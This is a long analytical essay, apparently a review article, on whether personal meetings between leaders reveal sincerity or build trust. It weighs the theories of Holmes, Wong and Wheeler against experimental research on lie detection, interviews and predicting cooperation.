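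Holmes could still be right that meetings reveal intentions, because the strength of an impression as evidence does not depend on which brain cells produced it. People may work out what others want through slower reasoning, or through learned patterns they could not describe. For the theory to hold, sincere and deceptive leaders must look or sound different, and observers must be able to tell. Without the mirroring system, there is no special reason to assume that observers can, so the claim has to rest on tests of how accurately people judge each other.

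### Reading a negotiator's emotions

Wong's account starts from appraisal theory and does not require mirror neurons. This psychological theory holds that emotions arise when people judge events against their own goals. A negotiator who wants to keep an island may become angry at a proposal to give it away. An observer who sees the anger and knows which proposal caused it can infer how much the negotiator cares about the island. Psychologists call this reverse appraisal, and Gratch and de Melo report evidence that people infer others' beliefs, desires and intentions from their emotional reactions to events.

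In this account, the meaning of an expression depends on what has just happened. A smile is reassuring when both leaders have just agreed to a cut, but alarming when one of them has just discovered a loophole. A leader who has prepared a friendly manner for the meeting may not have prepared a response to an unexpected offer, so a rival who wants information has reason to bring up something new and watch the reaction.

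Wong opens with a scene from the memoirs of James Baker, the American secretary of state, who was negotiating with President Hafez Assad of Syria in 1991. One of Assad's ministers warned Assad that Baker was angry. Assad seemed puzzled, since to him they were only negotiating. The two men then made eye contact, and Baker thought Assad realised that he had pushed too far. Assad would have learned less about Baker's limit from a transcript. But the story comes from Baker, who could only guess from Assad's expression what he had understood. Assad also seems to have needed his minister's help to recognise Baker's anger, even though they were in the same room.

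Negotiators can fake both anger and warmth. Wong anticipates this objection and argues that emotions remain informative both as indices and as deliberate signals. He cites experiments in which anger conveyed resolve, and others in which persistent anger reduced trust. A negotiator who fakes anger to look tough may therefore seem less reliable, which gives him some reason not to do it every time. The argument is weaker for reassurance, because warmth has no obvious drawback for a deceiver. Experiments have also found that people draw conclusions even from the programmed expressions of a computer character. Reverse appraisal explains how observers interpret an emotion they believe is genuine, but they must still judge whether it is.

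Wong's historical episodes also concern resolve more than peaceful intentions. Besides Baker's talks in Syria, they include the Fashoda crisis of 1898 (when Britain and France nearly fought over a fort on the Nile), the July 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In each, negotiators badly wanted to know how far the other side would go. Because outsiders can seldom establish what happened in private talks, Wong calls this evidence a "plausibility probe", meant to show that emotions deserve study rather than to prove that they decided anything.

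Wong also disagrees with scholars who think an emotion has meaning only in its social setting. He accepts that rules about who may show which emotion vary between cultures, and that diplomacy has its own rules, but he regards the basic emotions as universal. He argues that anger means dissatisfaction and blame almost everywhere. The variation may still matter in practice, because an observer has to know how much anger a rival normally shows before he can tell whether an outburst is unusual.

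Wong's "diplomats" include foreign ministers, ambassadors and unofficial envoys such as Robert Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, and most of the people in his account are not heads of government. If he is right, governments can gather evidence of each other's intentions in person without a summit. A summit has an advantage when the leader's own plans matter, because an ambassador's face shows the ambassador's own feelings about a proposal. His government may disagree with him or may not have told him its plans.

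### An action in the next minute and a policy for the next decade

The monkeys in Fogassi's experiment watched an action that would be over in seconds, while a leader at a summit may want to know whether his rival will keep to an arms agreement for ten years. Both are called "intentions", but the rival's movements at the summit don't correspond to decisions he will make about inspections years later. A meeting might plausibly help with questions about the nearer future, such as whether the rival is about to walk out or whether his latest offer is really his last.

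Holmes replies that observers need to grasp only specific intentions. A leader who can tell that a rival is sincere about a particular proposal does not need to know the rival's whole strategy. This restriction is sensible, but many of the questions that create a security dilemma are broader. Governments want to know what a rival will do with its power in circumstances that neither side has thought about.

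A small extension of the earlier model shows how quickly the value of an accurate reading declines. Suppose that a deceiver always cheats, and that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a sincere leader changes his mind or gives way to a successor who does. A leader starts at even odds, and his impression of his rival has a likelihood ratio of 4, far better than the sceptics would allow. He now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is sincere. The chance that the rival will still be cooperating after t years is

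0.8 × 0.9ᵗ,

which is 72 per cent after one year and 65 per cent after two. The trust threshold was two-thirds, so the impression is good enough to justify an agreement that depends on one year of good conduct but not one that depends on two. Even a leader who could read minds perfectly, and replaced 0.8 with 1, would fall just below the threshold after four years.

Leaders can partly solve this problem by dividing a long agreement into short steps and checking each one before taking the next. Correctly judging that a rival is sincere now would then help them take the first step.

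Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977 may be a case of leaders reading a rival's intentions in person. According to Stein, the visit led most senior Israeli leaders to read his intentions accurately, although he and Begin disliked each other intensely. They began to consider giving up the Sinai Peninsula in exchange for recognition and a permanent agreement, which had not been a serious option before. Hard bargaining followed, and the treaty lasted. The Israelis judged a fairly specific intention without any personal bond. But Sadat had enraged much of the Arab world by coming, which made the journey itself a credible signal. The Israelis might have drawn the same conclusion from watching it on television, without ever speaking to him.

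### What leaders believe about their own impressions

Hall and Yarhi-Milo also draw on neuroscience, but their finding that leaders treat personal impressions as evidence of sincerity is easier to defend. It concerns what leaders believe, so it would be true even if none of their impressions were reliable.

In Hall and Yarhi-Milo's two main cases, Neville Chamberlain used his impressions of Hitler to judge German sincerity in the late 1930s, and Ronald Reagan used his impressions of Gorbachev to judge Soviet sincerity in the late 1980s. Both men treated a personal impression as credible evidence, though only Chamberlain's trust ended in disaster. A shorter case, the 1961 Vienna meeting between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, shows that impressions can also lead to a negative judgement. Leaders therefore use summits to judge each other's sincerity, not merely to be polite or to justify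 a trust they had already decided on.

Governments seem to share this belief in personal evidence. Wong notes that Russia, Israel and the United States have funded research on foreign leaders' body movements. This spending suggests that they want such evidence, but it is a poor measure of the evidence's quality.

Yarhi-Milo found in the archives that leaders were impressed by vivid encounters while intelligence services counted weapons, a split she calls selective attention. It can make two parts of one government disagree even if each reasons correctly from the evidence it notices. Suppose a leader has a friendly conversation with a rival whose army is building new missile silos. The conversation is 1.2 times as likely if the rival is sincere as if the rival is not, and the silos are a quarter as likely. Starting from even odds, a leader who considers only the conversation will put the chance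 of sincerity at 55 per cent, and an intelligence service that considers only the silos will put it at 20 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct figure is 23 per cent, so the intelligence service loses very little accuracy by ignoring the conversation.

If Holmes is right and the conversation has a ratio of 4, the leader alone would arrive at 80 per cent and the service at 20 per cent. The correct figure would be 50 per cent, so both would be wrong by 30 percentage points. The conversation's vividness explains why the leader notices it, but not which of these ratios is correct.

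Holmes has since turned to the relationship between leaders. He told William & Mary that some leaders "hit it off" much as people do when dating, and that he hoped to predict which ones would before they met. He and Wheeler wrote about this in *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler 2019). Such chemistry can both help and hinder a leader who is trying to read a rival, since it may make each more open with the other but also less likely to notice signs of deceit. It could still be valuable if it changes what they are willing to do.

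## The case that repeated meetings create trust between leaders

In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that two leaders must come to trust each other as people before either can correctly interpret the other's peaceful gestures. In theories of costly signalling, a state makes a concession first, and this makes its rival more trusting. Wheeler once held a similar view. According to van de Wetering's 2018 review, also titled "Trusting Enemies", he and Ken Booth suggested in 2008 that a leader could begin with a dramatic gesture, a "leap in the dark". He now thinks the process starts when the leaders meet.

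### Why a concession can fail to reassure an enemy

Wheeler objects that a costly signal works only if the receiver sees it as costly. Suppose a sincere leader is four times as likely as a deceiver to withdraw troops. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the leader is sincere should raise it to 50 per cent after one withdrawal and 80 per cent after two. But if he explains the withdrawals away, as Stein says people usually do with an enemy's peaceful signals, he treats them as equally likely from either kind of leader and stays at 20 per cent however many he sees.

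Wheeler's example is Sadat's trip to Jerusalem. In the discussion by Jervis and colleagues, he argues that Begin did not see it as evidence of peaceful intent, although Stein says other senior Israeli leaders did. Wheeler and Stein may both be right, if those leaders believed Sadat before Begin did. Either way, Begin made peace without having a bond with Sadat.

### From empathy to trust without calculation

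Wheeler's process begins with what he and Booth call security dilemma sensibility, the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. Reagan, for instance, had an intuition that he could reassure a Soviet leader if the two of them could talk alone. At this stage the leader is guessing about the rival's motives, and Wheeler admits that acting on the guess is dangerous if the rival is in fact hostile. Leaders can test the guess by meeting, though the test may mislead them.

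During the meeting, each leader forms an impression of the other from his words, expressions and manner, which Wheeler calls an index of trustworthiness. If both impressions are good, a bond can develop. Each leader begins to see the other as a human being instead of the representative of a hostile state, and to treat the other's security as part of his own interests. If this goes far enough, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal, which Wheeler calls "trust as suspension". The leaders in the earlier model weigh the risk before accepting it, so they have only what he calls calculative trust.

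A bonded leader, who has stopped calculating whether his rival is sincere, will read ambiguous acts kindly. Suppose a rival's aircraft strays across the border, which is twice as likely to happen if the rival is a deceiver. A calculating leader who had put the chance of sincerity at 75 per cent would lower it to 60 per cent. That is below the two-thirds he needs to keep cooperating, so he would stop, even if the pilot had only lost his way. A bonded leader would assume that the pilot was lost and carry on. When both leaders are harmless, this keeps an accident from ending cooperation they both want.

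Wheeler, unlike Holmes, thinks a meeting can change what leaders want, but their theories overlap because a bond can form only after each leader has judged the other trustworthy. Van de Wetering points out that Wheeler relies here on research that presents people as excellent at judging trustworthiness face to face, and that he says too little about Chamberlain's misjudgement of Hitler. If leaders often misread strangers, some will form bonds with leaders who are deceiving them.

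Yarhi-Milo found a related problem in the book, which treats a favourable index as a precondition of the bond but also holds that leaders need a bond before they can interpret signals accurately. Wheeler replied that the index and the signals are different kinds of evidence. Leaders form impressions of each other in the room before they bond, and only afterwards can they correctly interpret acts of state, such as Sadat's journey. This removes the contradiction, but it means that leaders must be able to read each other in person before they can interpret an act such as a troop withdrawal.

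### What makes a meeting succeed or fail

*Trusting Enemies* describes how a bond between leaders develops, but it doesn't predict which leaders will form one. To explain why some do and others don't, Holmes and Wheeler turned to the American sociologist Randall Collins, who treats everyday encounters as rituals. In Collins's theory, people leave an encounter feeling energetic, confident and attached to each other if they are physically together, concentrate on the same thing, share a mood, and have some barrier separating them from outsiders. The shared concentration and mood strengthen each other, and repeated encounters can make the attachment last.

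The barrier can exist even when other people are in the room, as when interpreters and note-takers sat with Reagan and Gorbachev without becoming part of the encounter. It was more obvious in 2018, when North Korea's Kim Jong Un and South Korean president Moon Jae-in spent 30 minutes alone on a bench. Holmes and Wheeler set a high standard for the shared focus and shared mood. Both leaders must recognise that fear has trapped them in a conflict for which each is partly responsible, and each must know that the other recognises it. They must also see each other's humanity and identify with each other's interests.

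A meeting without these conditions may fail to create trust. This can happen when a leader assumes that his rival thinks as he would in the same position, or when he understands the rival's fears but never learns whether the rival understands his. Such a meeting can also damage the relationship, especially if one leader dominates the other. After meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, Kennedy said that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". He also said that each side now knew better where the other stood, so a meeting can inform leaders without creating trust.

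Personality has some effect on whether leaders bond. Holmes and Wheeler suggest that narcissists can work out what a rival thinks but struggle to share his feelings, while people who pay close attention to the impression they make may bond more easily. But personality cannot be the whole explanation, because two people who fail to bond at first may succeed later. By Wheeler's account, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, did not bond at two formal meetings but did at a private lunch in September 1998.

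The most precise evidence that Holmes and Wheeler cite comes from speed dating. McFarland, Jurafsky and Rawlings studied 1,100 four-minute dates between men and women. Couples felt a connection when the conversation centred on the woman, with the man expressing sympathy and appreciation and the woman talking about herself. Height and other personal traits explained a good deal of the variation, but the way the couple talked also mattered. These results support Collins's claim that a bond depends partly on the encounter itself. They do not show that people who feel a connection will later keep their promises, and a date would have counted as a success even if the man had convincingly faked his sympathy.

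### How far letters and video calls can replace a meeting

Collins doubts that people can form such strong attachments at a distance. Emails lack the rhythm of conversation, and a video call usually shows only the face. Holmes and Wheeler add that leaders on a video call cannot be sure that no outsiders are sitting off camera. They still think remote contact can help bring leaders to the point of meeting.

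Some diplomats have reached a similar conclusion from experience. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) published an argument that negotiators need to be together to start and finish a project. One foreign diplomat in Washington said he was managing well online during the pandemic, but he acknowledged that his government had a place on an important weekly call because he had got on well with the American organiser at an earlier meeting.

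Letters may do more than Collins expects. Wheeler and Holmes (2021), in *The strength of weak bonds*, argue that leaders must meet to form a strong bond but can form a weak one in writing. A weak bond reduces distrust and allows trust to grow gradually, which may be enough to calm a crisis. One of their cases is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters in 13 days, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Writing us back from the brink* (2026). The two leaders' earlier meeting in Vienna had gone badly, which made the crisis a hard test of the idea that letters can create a bond.

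The two men also had an overwhelming reason to avoid nuclear war, and they used the letters to negotiate the terms of a settlement. They might have reached it without trusting each other any more than before. If the letters did reduce distrust, that counts against the view that leaders can reassure an enemy only face to face. Holmes and Wheeler (2026) return to this relationship in *Interpersonal Diplomacy*, and according to the University of Oxford's description of the book, they also explore how leaders can use writing or virtual technology to reproduce parts of a meeting. Their position is therefore less strict than Collins's, since they hold that a strong bond requires presence but that a crisis may not require such a bond.

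### Whether the bond explains the cooperation

A personal bond cannot explain why two leaders cooperated if their cooperation is the only evidence of the bond. Before Trump met Putin in Helsinki in July 2018, Wheeler and Holmes came close to this circular reasoning in a post listed on the University of Birmingham's *Can Adversaries Become Friends?* page. They wrote that Trump would have some claim to have forged a personal bond with Putin if the meeting at least prepared the way for an eventual agreement. But two leaders who dislike each other can still sign an agreement that suits them both.

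Wheeler does not always infer trust from the outcome of diplomacy. He concludes that Vajpayee and Sharif bonded even though their peace process failed. Er-Win Tan's *Book Review* in Global Policy instead describes the case as an unsuccessful effort to build trust. Only evidence of what the two men privately thought of each other could settle this disagreement.

The later theory is also circular, but in a different way. Two leaders who have accepted shared responsibility for a conflict and identified with each other's interests have already done much of what a bond is supposed to help them do. It would not be surprising if they cooperated, and their cooperation would not show how they came to see things that way. They may have changed their minds because of each other's arguments, or because of years of an expensive arms race.

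Holmes and Wheeler also acknowledge that causation may run the other way. Leaders tend to meet when circumstances favour an agreement, so their meetings may look more productive than they are. Even the scene on the bench in Korea is ambiguous evidence, since Kim and Moon may have sat there alone because they already got on. Tan adds that hostile governments are often reluctant to meet because they fear looking weak abroad and being accused of appeasement at home. This reluctance may make meetings least likely between the leaders who most need to build trust.

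### Three cases and one successful agreement

Wheeler's book compares three relationships. Reagan and Gorbachev formed a bond and reached agreements. Vajpayee and Sharif also formed a bond, but the Pakistani army's attack on Indian positions at Kargil destroyed the peace process they had begun at Lahore. Barack Obama reached out to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, early in his presidency, but they never met and did not bond. Jervis found it discouraging, though not surprising, that only one case produced both a bond and an agreement.

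Stein thinks the theory has so many conditions that it may be "elegant but largely irrelevant". If a bond had five requirements, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being present, a meeting would satisfy all five only 17 per cent of the time. With three such meetings, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to 42 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because a leader who lacks empathy at the first meeting will usually still lack it at the third.

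Wheeler replied that his theory also covers leaders who have not completely suspended calculation. They can begin to bond and still weigh risks, as George H. W. Bush did with Gorbachev. Bush left Malta with a good opinion of their relationship, but early in 1990 he grew more worried about whether he could believe Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence against political movements in the Baltic republics. He was still calculating while the two negotiated the future of Germany. Wheeler's reply extends the theory to more leaders, but it also makes suspending calculation seem less important.

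The comparison with Iran is not very informative either, because much more than the lack of a meeting divided Obama and Khamenei. The foreign ministers, John Kerry and Mohammad Javad Zarif, rather than the leaders, had got to know each other by the time Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Kerry said they had laughed and smiled at the end of every meeting. Wheeler calls interpersonal trust an enabling condition of that agreement, but not a sufficient one. Hosking (2019), in another review titled *Trusting enemies*, accepts many of Wheeler's arguments but suggests that officials' background work also helps to explain his cases.

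### How a bond can hide a betrayal

A leader who gives his rival the benefit of the doubt is less likely to end cooperation over an accident, but he is also slower to stop cooperating with a cheat. Suppose a leader is 95 per cent sure that his rival is not cheating, then receives a series of reports that are each four times as likely if the rival is cheating. A calculating leader who needs to be at least two-thirds sure would stop cooperating after two reports. A leader who has bonded with his rival might treat each report as only twice as likely under cheating and need to be only two-fifths sure. He would go on cooperating until the fifth report, or indefinitely if he had stopped weighing the evidence altogether.

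Trump's reaction to North Korean missile tests in May 2019 shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise trust between leaders. Asked whether the tests were a breach of trust, he said he did not consider them one "at all", though he might at some point. His answer could reflect a bond with Kim Jong Un or a wish to protect a negotiation on which he had staked his reputation.

Wheeler and Holmes recognise that a leader may fake a bond. If Trump and Kim were both pretending and both knew it, neither would gain an advantage. The danger is that one leader pretends and the other believes him. Wheeler also raises the more hopeful possibility that leaders who start by acting out a friendship gradually come to feel it. He does not claim that face-to-face contact guarantees correct intuitions, and he and Holmes leave unresolved whether leaders with completely opposed goals can bond at all. The theory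 is therefore most useful when both leaders want to cooperate, but neither can know beforehand that the other does.

A bond between leaders may not survive once one of them notices repeated violations by the other. Simon and Simon (2024), who studied Jimmy Carter, Leonid Brezhnev and the Moscow–Washington hotline, conclude that a small "emotional community" may survive such violations only if it can eventually remove the violator, for instance through an election. Soviet citizens, unlike American voters, could not vote their leader out.

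### What independent evidence of a bond would look like

Wheeler names two signs that leaders have formed a bond. Their own words should show it developing, and neither should be calculating the risk that the other will betray him. Public declarations are weak evidence of a developing bond, because leaders can have other reasons to praise each other, as Trump and Kim both did. Private letters, memoirs and records of conversations would be better evidence, particularly if they date from before any agreement.

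It is harder to establish that a leader has stopped calculating the risk of betrayal, because he may worry about it without leaving any record. Wheeler also argues that a bond can exist while the military still plans for the other side's hostility, provided that the leader himself has stopped weighing the risk. This is reasonable, since armed forces plan for many things their leaders don't expect, but it means that military plans, which are some of the easiest evidence to collect, can't rule out a bond. A record of the leader privately asking what he would lose if his rival cheated would count against one.

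Holmes and Wheeler suggest detailed study of declassified transcripts, and mention wearable devices that measure speech patterns and how closely two people synchronize. Few governments would let their leader wear one to a summit, so researchers could instead give disguised transcripts to readers who did not know the outcome and ask them to rate each conversation for shared focus and mood. The sample would need to include unsuccessful meetings. If the ratings predicted how charitably each leader interpreted his rival's later actions, and advisers who saw the same intelligence interpreted those actions less charitably, researchers would have some evidence of a bond besides the agreement itself.

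After succeeding Reagan, Bush paused relations with the Soviet Union in early 1989. His decision fits the view that Reagan's trust in Gorbachev came from their meetings better than the view that it came from what Soviet concessions had shown about Soviet intentions. Bush had seen much the same concessions, but he lacked Reagan's history of meetings with Gorbachev. He may also simply have been more cautious than Reagan.

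## How well people judge sincerity and predict cooperation in experiments

Holmes's and Wheeler's theories both require that leaders can tell a sincere rival from a deceiver when they meet in person. Psychologists have tested this ability since at least 1941 by asking people to judge whether others are lying. In other experiments, strangers talk and then predict what the other will do in a game where each can cheat the other.

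### Telling lies from truths

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged statements made by 4,435 others. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, one from each of 16 strangers. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and usually half of the statements were lies. Most of the judges were students, and none had special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies.

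The judges therefore also accepted 53 per cent of the lies, which gives an impression of honesty a likelihood ratio of

0.61 / 0.53 ≈ 1.15.

An observer who starts at even odds and judges a speaker sincere should put the chance of sincerity at about 53.5 per cent. Bond and DePaulo checked this directly in 187 groups of judges who had heard equal numbers of truths and lies, and found that 54.1 per cent of the statements the judges believed were true. The likelihood ratio is close to the 1.2 in the sceptics' example and far below the 2 that a leader at even odds needs to reach the two-thirds threshold. An impression of dishonesty is equally weak evidence, and lowers the probability of sincerity only to about 45 per cent.

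Accuracy varied little between studies, which suggests that the average does not hide conditions in which people do well. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged more than 60 per cent, and the best group averaged 73 per cent. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgements, as one would expect if they were mostly luck.

Weak pieces of evidence can add up. Five independent impressions of honesty would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.01, just enough to raise the probability that a leader is honest from one-half to two-thirds. If the probability started at one in five, it would take fifteen such impressions to reach two-thirds. But all of them would have to be favourable, and someone who comes across as honest 61 per cent of the time would do so five times in a row in only 8 per cent of cases.

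Five meetings with the same rival are not five independent tests of his sincerity, because some people are more convincing than others. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), people in Germany watched videos of the same few speakers and judged correctly whether they were lying 55.7 per cent of the time. Speakers differed reliably in how believable they were and how easy their lies were to spot, but judges did not differ reliably in skill. In the extreme case, a deceiver who convinces his rival once will convince him every time, so the rival learns nothing new after the first meeting.

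*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016) found that interviewers were not significantly more accurate in second interviews than in first ones, though with only 22 interviewers the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The interviewers correctly identified 71 per cent of innocent suspects but only 40 per cent of guilty ones. Although they questioned suspects in person instead of watching recordings, their impressions of honesty had a likelihood ratio of 1.17, almost the same as in Bond and DePaulo's data.

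### What observers gain from seeing a face

Holmes says that a letter contains none of the evidence that a face provides. Bond and DePaulo found that judges distinguished lies from truths with an average accuracy of 50.5 per cent when they watched silent video, 53.0 per cent when they heard only sound, and 54.0 per cent when they had both. In experiments that compared media directly, judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who heard the speaker, with or without video. Judges who could see only the speaker's face could not tell lies from truths.

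These results are strong evidence against the idea that faces reveal deception in a way ordinary observers can use. Holmes could reply that the brain registers brief expressions unconsciously, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies of such implicit judgements. But an unconscious impression could do little to change a leader's policy unless it affected what he consciously concluded about his rival, and in that case it should make his judgements more accurate.

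Most of these judges were onlookers, whereas a leader at a summit takes part in the conversation. In 11 studies that compared the two positions, conversation partners were not significantly better than onlookers at spotting lies. They were, however, more inclined to believe the speaker. Across all the studies, people judged 65 per cent of statements to be true when the speaker was talking to them, and 56 per cent when the speaker was talking to somebody else. Being in the conversation seems to make people more trusting but not more accurate. This poses a problem for Holmes's argument but fits Wheeler's view that meetings create trust, although a deceiver would benefit from that trust as much as a sincere leader.

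These studies do not settle whether a meeting is better than a video call, because few compared the two directly. David DeSteno and colleagues (2012) came closer by having pairs of strangers talk either in person or by typed web chat, then play a game in which each decided how much to give the other. Those who had met in person predicted their partners' choices more accurately. But a web chat removes the voice as well as the face, so the experiment does not show that a leader would learn less from a good video link.

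### Why people miss lies

In *Why do lie-catchers fail*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to look for. They concluded that people are inaccurate mainly because the real signs are faint. The signs people relied on in practice matched the real ones fairly well. The impression most strongly linked with a judgement of deception was that the speaker seemed incompetent. Levine (2018) notes that people in every culture studied believe that liars avoid eye contact, but in the meta-analyses eye contact mattered much less to people's judgements than they say it does.

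*Deceptively simple* (2013) reports that an earlier review of 158 possible signs found that some, such as vocal pitch and the length of an answer, were related to lying. But these signs varied so much between people, and within the same person, that an observer could hardly use them. The argument continues, and *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024) still attributes part of people's difficulty in detecting lies to false beliefs about nonverbal behaviour.

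If the signs are faint, even a leader with a gift for reading people can learn little from them. Holmes expects leaders with high emotional intelligence to do best, but the German experiment found no reliable differences between judges. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a dispute over whether some people are much better than others at detecting lies. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman maintain that a minority detect certain lies very well, such as police officers judging lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, because they did not find such a wide range of ability once they corrected for luck in short tests. Three good guesses about foreign leaders are likewise too few to show that a president reads people well.

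People also tend to believe what they are told. According to truth-default theory (Levine 2014), they passively presume honesty and consider deceit only when something prompts them to. This works well in ordinary life, where most statements are true. If nine statements in ten were true, judges with Bond and DePaulo's average scores would be right about 60 per cent of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. That accuracy depends on most people being honest, so a leader could not rely on it when meeting a dishonest counterpart.

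*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this problem, since nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. Nobody knows the proportion of lies at summits. Bond and DePaulo add that it may vary, because liars who can choose whom to deceive should pick the people who trust them most. A rival planning one large deception would do best to save it for a leader he had formed a warm relationship with.

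Rival leaders may not start by presuming each other honest. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which has no special presumption of truth. In that account, people weigh each piece of information by how useful they think it is for telling lies from truth. A leader who considers his rival's record a better guide than the rival's friendly manner would therefore stay suspicious when they met. However, suspicion does not make people much better judges. In the studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to reject more of the truths, so a wary leader avoids being deceived partly by disbelieving sincere rivals too.

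Liars may not realise how hard they are to catch. In an experiment described in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego, recorded one true and one false account of a news event. The researchers paid them for being convincing and paid other people for judging the 200 videos correctly. The students expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones. Viewers did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

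A hostile leader who wrongly thinks his face will give him away may avoid telling a direct lie, or avoid the meeting. This would make promises given in person more credible, which could help honest leaders. The effect would disappear once he learned that he could lie undetected, and a career in politics gives him many chances to learn that.

### When an interview makes a prediction worse

A leader preparing for a summit usually has a file on his rival, so the meeting adds an impression to information he already has. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, found that people give weak impressions too much weight, which makes their judgments worse. Students in the study predicted other students' grades from past grades, which they knew were the best available guide, and in some cases also from an interview. Their predictions were less accurate when they had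 held an interview.

Dana and colleagues secretly told some interviewees to answer at random, choosing between possible answers by a rule unrelated to the truth. The interviewers did not notice, and still felt that they had got to know the person. In a second study, people who only watched a random interview made sense of it almost as readily. In a third, people expected interviews to improve their accuracy so much that they preferred a random interview to none.

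Dana and colleagues attribute these mistakes to two habits. Interviewers can fit almost any answer into a coherent picture of the person, which the paper calls sensemaking. They also give good evidence less weight when they have useless evidence to consider as well, which is known as dilution. If a leader does the same, he may judge his rival worse after an hour's conversation than he would from the file alone. His confidence would not show that he had judged well, since people who held meaningless interviews also felt confident.

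The comparison with diplomacy is imperfect. Past grades predict future grades unusually well, so the students' predictions had a lot of room to get worse. Even the best evidence about a rival's intentions is much less reliable, so a meeting can do less harm to a leader's predictions. The students were also assessing an ability that does not depend on the interviewer, whereas a rival's plans may depend partly on what the other leader says to him.

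### Predicting what a partner will do

People are better at predicting whether someone will cooperate with them. The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players cared only about money, they would all have the preferences of the hostile leader in the earlier model, so those who cooperate must have some other reason, such as a dislike of cheating a person they have just met.

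In a classic experiment published in 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let 99 people talk for 30 minutes in groups of three. The participants knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma game. Each player received $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Players who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem friendly, but participants still predicted each other's decisions better than chance.

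In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and reanalysed Jeannette Brosig's 2002 experiment. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that he expects it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means he cannot tell the two apart.

| | People | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
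|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| New study 1 | 60 | 168 | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| New study 2 | 84 | 167 | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| New study 3 | 158 | 283 | Groups of 2 or 3, 10–20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |

Combining these results with those of Frank's team and another replication gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The equivalent figure for lie detection in Bond and DePaulo's data is 1.46, so people seem somewhat better at predicting cooperation than at detecting lies. But the results varied more between studies than chance would explain, and the first new study found no ability to predict cooperation. Sparks and colleagues suggest that the larger groups in that study gave people less chance to get to know each other.

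An odds ratio of 2.19 is less impressive as evidence about one person. Suppose players expect cooperation from 75 per cent of those who will cooperate. The odds ratio then implies that they also expect it from about 58 per cent of those who will defect. A favourable prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and raises even odds to a probability of about 56 per cent. On the same assumption, the third new study's odds ratio of 4 implies a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and a probability of 64 per cent, nearly enough for the leader with a two-thirds threshold. That study may also be the closest to diplomacy, because players would learn what their partners had done. However, its wide interval means that the true odds ratio could be much lower or higher.

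Players may predict each other well partly because they choose whether to cheat. In most lie-detection experiments the researcher decides who lies, so even people who hate lying have to do it, and an observer gains nothing by correctly judging that someone is honest by nature. Bond and DePaulo regard this as a limitation of the research. Leaders also choose whether to deceive, so the games may come closer to what summits require, although they test only predictions of a choice that is a few minutes away.

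Players may make some accurate predictions without reading each other's intentions. Two players who have agreed to cooperate and enjoyed each other's company have reason to expect cooperation, and the conversation itself may have created the intention that each correctly predicts. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them. This fits Trager's point that unfriendly statements are more credible than friendly ones. Among the remaining players, the most common mistake was expecting too much cooperation.

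### Why talking in person raises cooperation

Conversation has a much larger effect on whether people cooperate than on how well they judge each other. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from games in which individual and collective interests conflict. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, with an effect of 1.21 for discussion in person and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who has talked face to face is more cooperative than 89 per cent of people who have not communicated. The figure for written messages is 68 per cent.

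The results do not show that people can detect sincerity face to face. Detection would raise cooperation between people who both meant well but lower it whenever someone recognised a cheat, so its overall effect would depend on how many cheats there were. A large average increase in cooperation is easier to explain if talking changes what people want or feel obliged to do. People who talk can agree on a plan and exchange promises, and many dislike breaking a promise to someone they have met. They may also come to care more about the others' payoffs, as one would expect from Wheeler's theory.

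Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups. This is hard to explain by face-reading, since a player in a large group has more people to assess and less time for each, whereas a public promise can bind the whole group at once.

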